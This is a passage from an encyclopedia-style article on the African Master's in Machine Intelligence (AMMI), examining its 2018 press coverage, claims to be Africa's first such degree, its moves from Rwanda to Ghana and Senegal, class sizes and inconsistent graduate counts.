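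Cissé told African Eye Report that Africans who wanted specialised skills usually had to leave for Europe or America. He hoped AMMI's graduates would build technology for farming, education and health in their home countries. He also thanked Facebook and Google, and said he knew how committed they were because he had worked for both. His praise is weak evidence of their commitment for the same reason, though he was open about the connection.

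In the release he said that AMMI would expand to other African countries "starting next year" and that his "secret dream" was that in five years its own alumni would teach every course.

### How much the press added

Most of the coverage was the institute's own text. In August ITWeb wrote a new opening for the July release and kept the long quotations. Technext's *AIMS Partners Google and Facebook to Launch Masters Program in Machine Intelligence* (2018) added a short explanation of AIMS. In October Pan African Visions and IT Edge News both ran the release that African Media Agency, a distribution company, had sent out for AIMS. The same figures in several outlets are therefore not independent confirmation.

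Quartz added a little more detail in August. It mentioned other African work in the field, including software for the humanoid robot Sophia, partly written in Ethiopia, and a Nigerian start-up's system for detecting asphyxia in newborns. It also reported that Amazon and the California Institute of Technology would supply lecturers. There is little sign that Quartz interviewed Cissé, however. One remark it attributed to him, about reducing the technology gap and enabling better governance, is almost the same as what AIMS and the sponsors had said jointly in July. African Eye Report attributed it to him again in October, so he was probably using a prepared text.

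Imperial College London published an article by MacKay with nearly the same headline and opening sentence as the one in Quartz. One writer may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used text from AIMS. Quartz's headline said the degree was "trying to close" a technology gap, while MacKay's said it "is closing" the gap, although the first class had not yet met. MacKay's article included new quotations from Deisenroth, who said that Africa took little part in AI research despite having the skills, and that he was looking for sponsors for an exchange programme that would be free for students.

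The local reporting was better. *The New Times* looked into the choice of Rwanda and raised the worry that AI would take people's jobs. Zomahoun replied that everyone would win, citing better medical diagnosis. His reply hardly addressed this concern, since patients can get better diagnoses while other people lose their work. The newspaper did not quote anyone who disagreed with him. *African Eye Report* interviewed a student, Annkah, and so recorded a first-hand account of the course from that autumn.

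*The future of AI research is in Africa*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2019, took the widest view and gave AMMI only a few sentences. By then the Deep Learning Indaba had chapters in 27 of Africa's 54 countries, Data Science Africa had been running annual workshops since 2013, and IBM had research laboratories in Nairobi and Johannesburg. The article also reported that visa trouble, which a master's degree in Kigali could not solve, often kept African researchers from the main conferences in the United States and Canada, and that they could easily fall behind in such a fast-moving field.

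Charity Wayua, who led IBM's Nairobi laboratory, trained people differently. She hired strong undergraduates to work alongside her staff and paid for them to take an online master's in computer science from Georgia Tech in the United States. Her scheme needed no campus or visiting lecturers, but it helped only people IBM had already hired.

None of these articles quotes an outside academic on whether AMMI was a good idea or includes any questions to the sponsors about their terms. The sharpest criticism that autumn was still Kotin's complaint that Google was doing too little.

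### Was it the first?

AIMS and the press described AMMI as the first programme of its kind in Africa, but some versions of the claim are much easier to defend than others. Zomahoun made the broadest claim, saying that a master's in machine intelligence "had never existed" in Africa and that no university had ever provided the training. Technext called AMMI the continent's first university programme in machine intelligence. Quartz was more careful and called it the first dedicated master's degree in the subject.

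Zomahoun's claim about training was wrong. The University of Cape Town was already recruiting for the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research's *Masters and Doctoral Scholarships in Artificial Intelligence*. Applications closed on 20 September 2018, more than three weeks before he spoke. The South African government funded the scholarships, which covered three areas of AI, including statistical machine learning. Master's students could get 100,000 rand a year for up to two years, and doctoral students 130,000 rand a year for up to three. Applicants for the master's needed an honours degree in computer science and a research topic that a member of the centre had accepted.

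The Cape Town degrees were research degrees in which each student worked on one topic with one supervisor, while AMMI's students took a common set of courses covering most of the field. This difference supports Quartz's narrower claim. It would be unfair, though, to discount the Cape Town degrees because the university registered them as computer science, since AMMI's own degree was formally a master's in mathematical sciences.

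Deisenroth listed two other Kigali institutions, Carnegie Mellon's Africa campus and the University of Rwanda, as parts of the city's growing machine learning community.

Proving the narrower claim would require a survey of master's degrees across the continent, including North Africa, where many universities teach in French or Arabic. Neither AIMS nor the newspapers mentioned conducting one, and *The New Times* qualified the claim with "reportedly". Five years later, AIMS Ghana (2023) still called the programme "the first of its kind in Africa", a phrase so vague that it is hard to refute. AMMI was certainly an early taught master's in machine learning in Africa, and it may have been the first that was free to students from the whole continent.

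### Expansion

AMMI's first expansion, to Ghana, happened on schedule, as Cissé had predicted. AIMS Ghana hosted the degree in the 2019–2020 academic year while the Rwandan centre continued to teach it.

Deisenroth had written that AIMS would offer the degree to 100 students the following year. AIMS later counted 77 students in the second class across the two centres, 32 per cent of them women, from 18 countries. The class was still two and a half times the size of the first. Deisenroth also expected AIMS Rwanda to offer doctoral and research positions in machine learning in 2019. AIMS started a doctoral programme in climate science that year but one in data science only in 2021, with eight students, according to the *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2021* (2021) of AIMS UK Foundation, the institute's British charity.

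Turok had wanted a network of centres like the one in Kigali, but that did not happen. When AMMI moved to Senegal in January 2021, it went back to a single campus, and the classes there became smaller.

| Start of class | Country | Students | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Rwanda | 31 | AIMS, in Pan African Visions |
| 2019 | Rwanda and Ghana | 77 | AIMS |
| January 2021 | Senegal | 39 | AIMS Senegal |
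| 2022 | Senegal | unknown | |
| January 2024 | Senegal | 15 | Mabiala |
| By February 2025 | Senegal | about 15 | Mabiala |

AIMS opened applications for the 2022 class from Dakar on 4 November 2021, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *AIMS launches applications for the fourth intake* (2021). Applicants for the class of January 2024 had all of October 2023 to apply, according to the release in Platform Africa's *AIMS Invites Applications for the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Program*. The first applicants had ten days. By October 2023, the campus was in Mbour, on the coast south of Dakar.

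AIMS did not explain why the classes shrank. A lack of funding seems the most likely reason, since every student had a full scholarship, but the sponsors' later payments are not public.

### How many people graduated

The published totals are inconsistent. In August 2021 AIMS reported "close to 200" graduates. Ten months later, in a release that Brand Spur published as *AIMS partners with Google to pursue joint research interests* (2022), it said the programme had trained over 100.

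Only the lower figure is credible. AIMS UK Foundation counted 78 AMMI graduates in the year to June 2021, 26 women and 52 men, nearly all of whom must have been from the second class. If all 30 remaining members of the first class had also finished, the total would be 108. Adding the 39 students in Senegal, who were still partway through their year in August 2021, brings it to only 147.

The most recent total, by contrast, seems too low. AIMS-NEI (UK) reported 144 AMMI alumni up to June 2025, exactly a third of them women. That is only 36 more than the 108 from the first two classes, and the 2021 class could account for all 36. The classes of 2022 and 2024 seem to be missing. The same table gives zero for 2024–2025, although the students who started in January 2024 should have finished in that period. The charity probably lacked up-to-date figures for AMMI. Its table also has a misprint in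 the total for men, so it was not checked very closely.

Facebook forecast an opportunity for "hundreds" of students. The classes of known size add up to 177 students by early 2025, and the 2022 class would bring the number who started to around 200. After more than six years, the forecast was therefore about right if "hundreds" means two hundred. By the charity's count of 144, it was too optimistic.

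Facebook had also hoped that many graduates would go on to doctorates or research laboratories. The European Mathematical Society reported that 81 per cent of AMMI graduates had moved into employment by December 2022, the highest share for any AIMS programme. For the whole AIMS network, the British charity had reported 61 per cent in employment and 35 per cent in further study in 2021. If AIMS counted each graduate only once, at most 19 per cent of AMMI's had gone on to further study, so AMMI probably sent a smaller share into doctorates than the regular master's did. The number of AMMI graduates who took jobs in research laboratories is unknown.

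### Alumni as teachers

The five years in Cissé's prediction ended in October 2023. He had repeated the prediction to MIT Technology Review in 2019, when he was telling his students that in five years they would be leading the field and coming back to teach. Counted from then, the five years would end in 2024.

It had not come true by either date. Jérémie Mabiala, a mathematician who joined the class of January 2024, learned computer vision from Laurens van der Maaten and kernel methods from Jean-Philippe Vert, who had taught the first cohort in 2019. Mabiala then returned to the Senegalese centre as a resident tutor. In *Resident tutor fellowship at AIMS Senegal* (2025), Mabiala described running introductory sessions on programming, linear algebra and machine learning and helping students with coursework. Van der Maaten was still teaching computer vision, now with Natalia Neverova.

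AIMS has not published a full list of lecturers, so some alumni may have taught courses. But the timetable was never realistic. A 2019 graduate who went straight into a doctorate would have finished it in about 2023, with little time left to become one of "the best scientists in the field". Tutoring is a more natural first step, and at least one graduate, Mabiala, took it. In 2019 AIMS also set up a College of Professors to build a resident faculty, partly to reduce its network's reliance on volunteer lecturers from abroad.

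### AMMI in 2025 and 2026

The class that Mabiala tutored in early 2025 had about 15 students from more than eight countries, as far apart as Senegal and Comoros. So AIMS had not stopped admitting students, even though graduates were missing from the charity's accounts. In its recruitment guidance, AIMS (2026) still offered AMMI, but only in Senegal. Rwanda, where the degree began, offered data science, mathematical sciences and mathematical epidemiology instead.

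AIMS now teaches AI to more students in South Africa than in Senegal. AIMS South Africa introduced the master's in AI for Science in February 2023 as a "companion" to AMMI (AIMS South Africa, 2023). Its 2024–2025 graduating class had 45 students, three times as many as AMMI's.
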